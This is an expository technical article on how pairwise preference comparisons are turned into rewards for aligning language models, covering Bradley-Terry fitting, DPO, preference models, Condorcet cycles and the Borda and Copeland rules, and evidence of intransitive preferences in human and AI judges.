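# Policy-Dependent Reward Functions and Arbitrary Pairwise Preferences in Language Model Alignment

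## From pairwise comparisons to a trained language model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that people like its answers better. The training data usually consists of comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The training algorithms, however, need a score for each individual answer that sets how strongly to encourage it. Converting comparisons into these scores can lose information. Policy-dependent rewards are meant to avoid this loss by scoring each answer on how often it beats the answers the model currently gives.

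### Policies and preference functions

A language model takes a request, called the prompt x, and assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call this distribution the policy, π(y | x), a term from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. Running the model draws one response from the policy, and training changes these probabilities.

On the judges' side stands the preference function, P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response y'. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it this way and require that the two orders of a pair add up:

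P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1

The meaning of P depends on who is in the pool of judges. With one person, P measures how consistently that person chooses. With a population, it combines disagreement between people with each person's inconsistency, which a developer might want to keep separate. A value of 0.7 can mean that 70% of people firmly prefer y, or that everyone chooses y seven times in ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that standard methods treat such disagreement as noise around a shared truth, even where people hold different values. The judge can also be another AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used in *Direct Nash Optimization*.

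*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The judges were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's written guidelines and worked on prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If the contractors had split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, that rate would correspond to a P of roughly 0.84. To limit costs, only one contractor labeled most comparisons, so the developers observed single draws from P rather than P itself. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model is aligned to this group, under these instructions, and not to humanity at large.

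### Collecting comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior with no obvious reward formula.

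This difficulty is worse for text, because nobody can write down a function that measures how good a poem or an explanation is. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data the proxy signal for that missing function. Many interfaces let a judge mark how much better one response is than another, but Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains only on which response was chosen and which was rejected.

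For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref, from which later training starts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36.

### Fitting a reward

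The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a single number that does not depend on what the response is up against, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the preference:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and in general the gap equals the logarithm of the odds. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

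Developers find the rewards by maximum likelihood: they choose the function r that makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser of each comparison, they minimize

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

In practice r is a neural network, typically a copy of the imitating model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Each training step pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down. The push is proportional to the probability the network had assigned to the loser winning, so a verdict it already predicted confidently changes the network little.

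The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set the overall level by shifting the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) determine what this procedure recovers when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false. They prove that minimizing L(r) is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true preferences and the ones the rewards predict, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair occurs in the data. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the fit therefore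 returns the true P whenever some set of rewards can produce it. Otherwise it returns the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, and which one is closest depends on which pairs the judges saw.

Pukdee and colleagues show that preference data always fit the Bradley-Terry model if winners and losers come independently from two separate sources, a good one and a bad one. The reward is then the logarithm of the response's probability under the good source divided by its probability under the bad one. Some synthetic data come close to this. Lambert describes sampling one response with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and another without it, then marking the first as chosen. When people compare two samples from the same model, their choices are not guaranteed to fit.

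Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers the lower-scored option shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows. But people make careless mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues added an assumed 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another about as often.

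### Optimizing the policy

With a reward in hand, developers look for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and the KL term is the average over prompts of E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and τ sets the penalty's strength. (Many papers write β for τ, while Halpern and colleagues use β for 1/τ.) The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones it was trained on. Without it, the policy would find strange responses that the reward model scores highly but that read badly, or would collapse onto a single answer.

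OpenAI carried out this step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of those that score better than expected, a little at a time. The objective also has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Define a candidate policy

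π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x)

Put this expression for r back into the objective. For each prompt the reference policy cancels, and what remains is

τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

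The first part does not depend on π. The second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum. Training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly for a language model, and developers use algorithms like PPO instead.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and judges prefer A 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the reference policy gives each response 50% and τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(ln 9) = 9, so the trained policy produces A 90% of the time.

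The match between the two 90% figures is no accident. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, exp(r) is proportional to an implicit distribution over responses from which the judge can be thought of as choosing. A uniform reference and τ = 1 reproduce exactly that distribution. Other settings do not:

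| Judges preferring A | Reference probability of A | τ | Trained probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 2 | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.5 | 98.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 1 | 69% |
| 55% | 50% | 0.1 | 88% |

In the last row, judges are almost evenly split, yet with a weak KL penalty the policy produces the slightly favored response nearly nine times in ten. Halpern and colleagues warn about this amplification because a reward error that looks minor during fitting can become large after optimization.

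Whether 90% is the right answer in the example depends on why 10% of judges preferred B. If A and B are two styles of poem, giving B occasionally serves a real minority taste. If B contains a factual error that those judges missed, there is no good reason to give it. The formula treats both cases alike, and how much of the minority view survives depends on τ, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

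The method still worked. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to answers from the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the rearranged formula above can replace the reward model altogether. It expresses the reward of a response through the policy that is optimal for it. Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that gap the intractable term τ log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and vanishes. Substituting into the fitting loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

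L(π) = −Σ log σ( τ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − τ log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

Every quantity here is a probability that the language model or its reference copy can compute. Developers therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in ordinary classification, without a separate reward network or sampling during training. In the two-response example, a policy that gives A 90% has log-ratios of ln 1.8 for A and ln 0.2 for B. The gap is ln 9, so the predicted preference is 0.9, as expected. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

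DPO's implicit reward, τ log(π/π_ref), depends on the policy but still gives each response a single number. The calculation does not compare a response with the others the model is likely to produce, and the predicted preference is still the logistic function of the difference between two rewards. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) make the same point in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. They identify two approximations in the standard pipeline: converting pairwise comparisons into single scores, and relying on the reward model to generalize to new text. DPO removes only the second approximation.

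### Reading one response or two

The alternative is to train a network to estimate P directly. A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a score. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs an estimate of P(y ≻ y' | x), without assuming that it comes from a difference between scores. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two responses, then training it further on human comparisons.

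They also point out that a reward model scores each response on its own, so its score amounts to a comparison with the typical responses in its training data, and the best-fitting scores can change when the data change. A preference model takes both responses as input. With unlimited data and a perfect network, its best estimate for a pair is the true P for that pair, whichever policy supplied the examples. With finite data, its estimates also depend on the policy, though less than a reward model's scores do, because any network is less accurate on kinds of text that were rare in its training data.

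A preference model doesn't score responses individually, as PPO requires. A reward model does, and it needs only nine scores for nine responses, but those scores have to account for 36 separate preference probabilities. Sometimes they cannot. Rosset and colleagues give the example of cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

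## Which preferences a single score per response can represent

A reward can represent judges' preferences in three senses, from strictest to weakest. In the first, the rewards reproduce the probability P(y ≻ y') for every pair of responses. In the second, the response that wins more than half the time in each pair has the higher reward. In the third, if there is a response that a majority prefers to each other response (a Condorcet winner), it has the highest reward.

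A reward that reproduces the preference probabilities also reproduces the majority preferences, and a reward that reproduces the majority preferences ranks the Condorcet winner first. But a Bradley-Terry fit can miss a suitable reward even when one exists, so we need to check separately whether such a reward exists and whether the fit finds it. The examples below all use a single prompt, so the notation omits x.

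### Reproducing the probabilities

Write L(y, y') for the log-odds that y beats y', which is log(P(y ≻ y')/P(y' ≻ y)). The Bradley-Terry model sets L(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'). For any three responses a, b and c, the reward of b then cancels:

L(a, b) + L(b, c) = r(a) − r(b) + r(b) − r(c) = L(a, c)

Conversely, if the log-odds add up in this way along every triple and no probability is exactly 0 or 1, the Bradley-Terry model is exact. To construct the rewards, we can pick any response z, give it a reward of 0, and give every other response y the reward r(y) = L(y, z). Then L(y, y') = L(y, z) + L(z, y') = r(y) − r(y'), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

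This is a much stronger condition than transitivity, which requires only that if a majority prefers a to b and a majority prefers b to c, a majority also prefers a to c. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) draws this distinction for Elo ratings. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c. These preferences are transitive. But the odds in the first two pairs are 1.5 to 1, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 in the third, or a probability of about 0.69. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks the three responses correctly but predicts probabilities of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.63 instead of 0.60 for every pair.

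Replacing the logistic function with another curve still restricts which preferences a single score can represent. Halpern and colleagues describe a wider family of models in which P(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')) for some increasing function F. If F is strictly increasing and P(a ≻ b) = P(b ≻ c) = 0.6, then the score gap from a to b equals the gap from b to c. The gap from a to c is twice as large, so P(a ≻ c) must be above 0.6.

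Counting free parameters shows how rarely an exact match is possible. A preference table for n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 probabilities that can vary independently. Rewards supply only n − 1 free numbers, because only the gaps between them matter. For a hundred responses that is 4,950 probabilities against 99 free numbers. The shortfall, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, is the number of triples that include z, and each of those triples imposes one condition on the table. (Models that give each response several numbers can express more.)

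Almost every table therefore deviates at least slightly from the Bradley-Terry form, and the size of the deviation matters. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure it by the cycle sum L(a, b) + L(b, c) + L(c, a), which is zero whenever Bradley-Terry holds. In the 60% example, the cycle sum is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. For reward networks that convert a response into a list of features and then score the features, they split the avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from features too coarse to separate responses that judges can tell apart. The second comes from comparisons that no set of scores can satisfy together. They prove a lower bound on the second part that grows with the square of the cycle sum, for rewards that never predict a more lopsided split than the features support.

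Finer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second, because they expose more conflicting comparisons. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features on three datasets of real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, so a developer cannot count on a richer network to remove the problem.

### Reproducing the majorities

Training might still work well if the rewards matched the majority preference on every pair of responses and were wrong only about the size of the majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025, accepted by the Annals of Statistics) determines when such rewards exist. Under its definition, a reward captures a preference function if r(y) > r(y') whenever P(y ≻ y') > 1/2. This definition doesn't depend on any formula linking rewards to probabilities,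 so it covers Bradley-Terry and every alternative to it.

**Theorem (Liu and colleagues).** For any finite set of at least three responses in which no pair splits judges exactly in half, some response-level reward captures the preferences if and only if the set contains no Condorcet cycle.

A single score per response cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and so on, and the last response to y₁. To give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair, a reward would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > … > r(y₁), which no numbers satisfy.

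For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Then at least one response is unbeaten. If every response lost to some other, one could start anywhere, step to a response that beats it, then to one that beats that, and continue. The set is finite, so the walk would eventually return to a response it had already visited, and the loop, read backwards, would be a Condorcet cycle. Give the unbeaten response the highest reward and set it aside. The remaining responses contain no cycle either, so one of them is unbeaten among those that remain; give it the next highest reward, and repeat until none are left. Each response beats everything that was still present when it was set aside, so the rewards agree with every majority. ∎

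Liu and colleagues prove this direction by lining up all the responses in a chain, each beating the next. The version above uses only one of their lemmas, and it also shows that a set of responses without ties or cycles always has a Condorcet winner.

The standard example of a cycle needs only three groups of judges of equal size. From best to worst, the first group ranks the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, the second y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₃, y₁, y₂. Suppose y₁ is a brief answer, y₂ a medium one and y₃ a long one. The first group prefers shorter answers. The second wants some detail and would rather have too much than too little. The third wants a long answer, and its second choice is a brief one. Each entry below is the probability that a judge prefers the response in the row to the one in the column.

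| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each judge is consistent, and the cycle comes only from pooling their preferences. Its cycle sum is 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.1. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, so the trained policy stays at the reference policy. This reward predicts new verdicts correctly half the time, while a preference model that matched the table would be right two-thirds of the time. The difference is hard to see in the fitting loss, which is 0.69 per comparison against a minimum of 0.64.

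Munos and colleagues obtain a table of the same kind from three equally common types of judge, each with a firm view on one pair and no preference on the other two. If one type becomes slightly rarer, the fitted rewards are no longer tied. One response has a slightly higher reward than the others, and a policy trained without a KL penalty produces only that response. If the same type instead becomes slightly more common, a different response becomes the only one the policy produces.

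Checking every triple of responses is enough to rule out cycles of every length. Liu and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They suppose that the shortest cycle, y₁, y₂, …, yᵣ, has more than three members, where a majority prefers each response to the next and yᵣ to y₁. There are no ties, so a majority also prefers either yᵣ to y₂ or y₂ to yᵣ. If it prefers yᵣ to y₂, the responses from y₂ to yᵣ form a cycle without y₁. If it prefers y₂ to yᵣ, then y₁, y₂ and yᵣ form a cycle of three. Both cases produce a shorter cycle, which contradicts the supposition. For nine responses, there are 84 triples to check.

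The absence of ties matters here. In an example from Liu and colleagues' appendix, four judges rank four responses in the same circular order, each starting one place later. Each response beats the next by three votes to one, so the four form a cycle. Responses opposite each other on the circle tie, so no three form a cycle.

### Putting the Condorcet winning response first

If the top response is all that matters, a suitable reward always exists: give the Condorcet winning response a 1 and everything else a 0. This works even when the other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three beat one another in a circle, while the fourth beats all of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The remaining difficulty lies in the fitting, and it can arise without any cycle. Take

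P(a ≻ b) = 0.51, P(a ≻ c) = 0.51, P(b ≻ c) = 0.99

Consider three responses where a majority prefers a to both b and c, and a majority prefers b to c. A reward with r(a) > r(b) > r(c) represents all three majorities. However, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks b first if a wins narrowly and b beats c by a wide margin.

The reason lies in a property of the fit. At the minimum of the fitting loss, a small change in any single reward has no first-order effect. For response y, this means that

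average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

where z runs over the opponents drawn from the comparison distribution, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win. The fitted rewards therefore reproduce each response's overall win rate, even when they get the individual pairs wrong. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the response with the higher win rate has the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They point out that ranking by average win rate is the Borda rule, a voting method named after the 18th-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda.

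In the example, a wins on average 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 of its two contests, b wins 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48, and c wins 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. With a's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.69 for b and −0.78 for c.

| Pair | True probability | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| a over c | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| b over c | 0.99 | 0.81 |

A probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 between the scores of b and c, but the two probabilities of 0.51 require both scores to be just 0.04 below a's, so no three scores can match all three probabilities. The fitted scores rank b above a, against the narrow majority, because misranking a near-even pair lowers the likelihood only slightly.

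A policy that always gave b would lose to one that always gave a by only 49 to 51, which hardly matters. But the same failure occurs with much larger majorities. Bertrand and colleagues study the family of tables in which a beats both b and c with probability γ, and b beats c with probability δ. The fit ranks b above a whenever b has the higher win total, which happens when 1 − γ + δ > 2γ, or equivalently γ < (1 + δ)/3. With δ = 0.99, the fit puts b first even if 66% of judges prefer a to each of the others.

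Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. The table above could come from a population in which 50% rank the responses a, b, c, 1% rank them a, c, b, and 49% rank them b, c, a. In that population, 51% of judges think a is the best response and the other 49% think it is the worst, while only 1% put b last. Halpern and colleagues describe favoring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones as the characteristic strength of the Borda rule, and they also report the classic complaint that the rule rewards blandness. A developer who wants a compromise might be happy with b. But b leads because almost all judges prefer it to c, a response that a good model would rarely produce.

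Developers can remove the margins before fitting by replacing the judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict. Then a wins two contests, b one and c none, and the fit ranks them correctly. Halpern and colleagues note that the developers of many prominent systems do this. The resulting method is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, so a Condorcet winning response always comes first. But majority verdicts discard the difference between 51% and 99%, and they require many judgments per pair, about 10,000 to tell 51% from an even split with reasonable confidence.

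In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fitting a reward and optimizing a policy. They show that RLHF respects majorities and Condorcet winning responses under conditions they consider mild. Dong and colleagues summarize the key condition as a single evaluator labeling each comparison, which resembles how OpenAI collected most of its InstructGPT data. But with one label per pair, the majority in the data is just that label, and when the population is split 51 to 49, the label will match the minority's view almost half the time.

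So far each response has had its own freely adjustable reward. In a real reward model, all the rewards depend on the same network parameters, which can cause worse errors. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) analyzes rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. For Bradley-Terry and a broad class of other fitting losses, the fitted reward can rank two responses the wrong way round even when every judge prefers the same one. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit has limited flexibility, which goes to the directions in feature space that affect the loss most, and the two responses may differ along a direction that affects it little. A fit with free rewards never makes this error if each judge ranks the responses consistently, because the response every judge prefers then has the higher win rate.

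Other fitting procedures can do better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming to find rewards that rank the Condorcet winner first and respect unanimous preferences. These rewards also match every majority preference if there is no Condorcet cycle. The theorem of Liu and colleagues implies that no single score per response can do so when there is a cycle.

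### How the choice of pairs changes the rewards

The win rate in the Borda rule is an average over opponents, so the fitted ranking depends on which opponents appear in the data. Suppose the developer draws both sides of each comparison independently from the same distribution, in which c makes up a share p of the responses. Response a's win rate exceeds b's by

0.01(1 − p) − 0.48p

which is positive only if p is below 1/49, or about 2%. A response that almost everyone likes less than b decides whether a or b comes first, unless it is nearly absent from the data. If the developer never compares b with c directly, a also comes first, but the fit then treats b and c as equally good.

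In the 2/3 cycle, any response can get the highest reward, depending on which pair is left out of the data. Without comparisons between y₃ and y₁, Bradley-Terry fits the remaining data perfectly, with y₁ first and y₃ last. The fitted rewards predict that 80% of judges prefer y₁ to y₃, but only a third do.

Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. Whenever the best Bradley-Terry fit gets some pair wrong, another distribution over the same responses yields different reward gaps. Their proof takes such a pair, y and y', and makes y' more common in the data. The new fit has to reproduce y's overall win rate, which the old rewards no longer match, so the rewards must change.

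Paraphrases can cause the same shift by accident. A language model may word one answer in dozens of ways, and each version counts as another opponent. In the example, a still ranks first if c has a single version with a 1% share, but three versions with 1% each are enough to put b first. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. With these weights, adding a close paraphrase barely changes the rewards. The rewards still depend on how developers choose to measure similarity.

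The practical harm from this is less clear. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* compares the distribution that supplied the training comparisons with the model's own outputs before RLHF. If the two match, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful to the average user as the best possible one. If they differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. However, these results concern average usefulness rather than majority preference, and ranking b above a may not be an error when judged by average usefulness.

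### Comparing policies rather than responses

A reward can represent preferences between responses exactly and still rank two policies differently from how judges would. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley-Terry is exact, with rewards of 0 for y₁, ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for y₂ and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for y₃. One policy produces y₁ two-thirds of the time and y₂ one-third, and a second always produces y₃. The first policy has the higher average reward, 0.73 against 0.69, but judges prefer the second policy's response 50 times in 99, slightly more than half. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of winning is a logistic function of the reward gap, which flattens at large gaps, so the high reward of y₂ raises the first policy's average reward more than its chance of winning.

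Policies can form a cycle even when responses do not. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins, so using the number itself as the reward ranks every pair of responses correctly. Three policies choose uniformly from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. All three have an average reward of 5, so average reward does not rank one above another. The cycle also occurs under an exact Bradley-Terry model, for instance with rewards of ten times each number, since the larger number then wins almost every time.

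Always answering 9 beats all three policies, so the cycle would not matter to a developer who could train any policy. In practice, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, and a neural network cannot set its answer to each prompt independently. Among the policies that training can still reach, the one with the highest average reward may lose to another most of the time.

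## How often real preferences form cycles

A single score per response cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, so the case for a more expressive reward depends on how often cycles occur and how large their majorities are. In theory, a large set of responses almost certainly contains a cycle, but this result relies on assumptions that real answers probably violate. Most measurements come from AI judges, and some of the inconsistencies in their choices are clearly errors.

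### What random rankings predict

A consistent judge can rank three responses in six ways, so a population of such judges is a mix of six groups. Liu and colleagues simulated these populations, treating every possible mix as equally likely, and about 6% had cyclic majorities.

The chance of at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. Suppose three judges each rank all the responses at random. For any three responses, there are 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. These are the combinations in which the judges hold, in any order, the three rankings from the 2/3 example or the same three reversed. If 99 responses are divided into 33 separate triples, a judge's rankings within different triples are independent, so the chance that none of the 33 forms a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%. The 99 responses contain 156,849 triples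 in all, of which about 8,700 would be cyclic on average.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A judge builds a ranking from the top down, choosing one response at a time. At each step, the probability of choosing a remaining response is proportional to its weight. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

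**Theorem (Liu and colleagues).** If at least three judges independently draw their rankings of n ≥ 3 responses from a Luce model whose weights all lie between two positive numbers A and B, then a Condorcet cycle exists with probability at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n). The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on A, B and the number of judges, but not on n.

This theorem concerns majorities within the panel, which can differ from those in the population the panel comes from. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn judge prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log λ, so the population has no cycles. Cycles appear only because a small panel is an imperfect sample. With three responses of weights 4, 2 and 1, for example, 2.5% of three-judge panels have a cycle, and the figure shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Such a cycle is real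 if the three judges are the only people who matter, but if they represent millions of users, it is sampling error and should be removed by fitting a Bradley-Terry reward.

A cycle also need not include the best responses. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie, any set of responses splits into ranked tiers. Each tier is either a single response or a cycle, and every response beats all those in lower tiers. A developer who wants only the best answer cares mainly about the top tier. A cycle among three wrong answers in a lower tier matters only if it distorts the scores of responses above it.

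The top tier is a single response when one response is a Condorcet winner. Under the Luce model, as the number of responses n grows, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls much more slowly than the chance that there are no cycles. With m judges, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three judges this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses cut the chance only about tenfold. With an even number of judges it is 1/n.

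### Why real answers may cycle less

Bounding the weights is a strong assumption. Every response's weight must lie between A and B, so a larger set contains more and more responses of nearly equal quality. Real samples also include wrong or unreadable answers that almost every judge rejects.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to one prompt also tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles. A hundred samples might contain only five substantively different answers. Someone who prefers one answer to another will usually prefer its paraphrases too, so the chance of an important cycle is closer to that for five responses than for a hundred. Cycles among paraphrases may be common, but it hardly matters which paraphrase the model gives.

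Judges may also agree on how the answers are related even when they disagree about which is best. Suppose each judge in the 2/3 example has a favorite length and likes answers less the further they are from it. Then nobody ranks the medium answer last, so anyone who prefers the brief answer to the medium one also prefers the medium one to the long one. If a majority prefers brief to medium, the same people prefer brief to long, so there can't be a cycle in which brief beats medium, medium beats long and long beats brief. The same argument starting from the long answer rules out the reverse cycle. The cycle in the example depends on the third group, which likes long answers best and medium ones least.

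This protection weakens when answers differ in several ways, such as length, tone, accuracy and caution, because judges can disagree about which matters most.

### Evidence from people

Individuals can have cyclic preferences too. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which each small increase in the prize came with a small decrease in the chance of winning. Some participants took the larger prize when the odds were almost the same, but took the better odds when the odds differed a lot, which produces a cycle. A judge who ignores small differences in accuracy but not large ones could form the same kind of cycle over a series of answers, each slightly better written and slightly less accurate than the last.

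In 2011 the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that much of the evidence for cyclic preferences also fits people who always have a consistent ranking, but whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites a 2022 study by the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues as evidence that some human preferences are intransitive. Because people tend to decide more slowly when they like two options about equally, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate preferences from noise, and they attributed some of the cycles to real preferences.

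Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper on cycles in pooled preferences by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found a cycle in a poll about Danish voters' preferred prime minister. This example shows that large electorates can have cyclic majorities, but a single case doesn't show how common they are.

More recent data show that sharp disagreement between people's rankings does not necessarily produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) analyzes human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. A mix of three rankings fit these choices best. The largest, accounting for 59% of comparisons, protects children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, does roughly the reverse and protects doctors and executives.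 The remaining 15% follow a ranking unrelated to the first. If the choices in the largest group always followed its ranking exactly, that group would decide every majority and there could be no cycle. Real choices are noisier, so a cycle remains possible.

The datasets that developers use to train language models provide even less evidence about cycles, because many of them rule out cycles by design. The InstructGPT comparisons, for example, came from rankings, and comparisons taken from one ranking cannot form a cycle. A dataset with only two responses per prompt has no triples to check. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but nearly all come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Those labels follow the order of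 the scores, so they cannot form a cycle whatever the voters' preferences were.

Some experiments create cycles on purpose. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. Its cyclic test set consists of triples of responses in which A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. The set is a fair test of whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but it doesn't measure how often judges produce one.

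### Evidence from AI judges

AI judges are easier to study because researchers can ask them for as many comparisons as they like. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one language model compares the answers of others. For each set of three models, they had the judge compare each pair of answers twice in each order, then averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the three models compared. The range for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was 20.9% to 22.9%.

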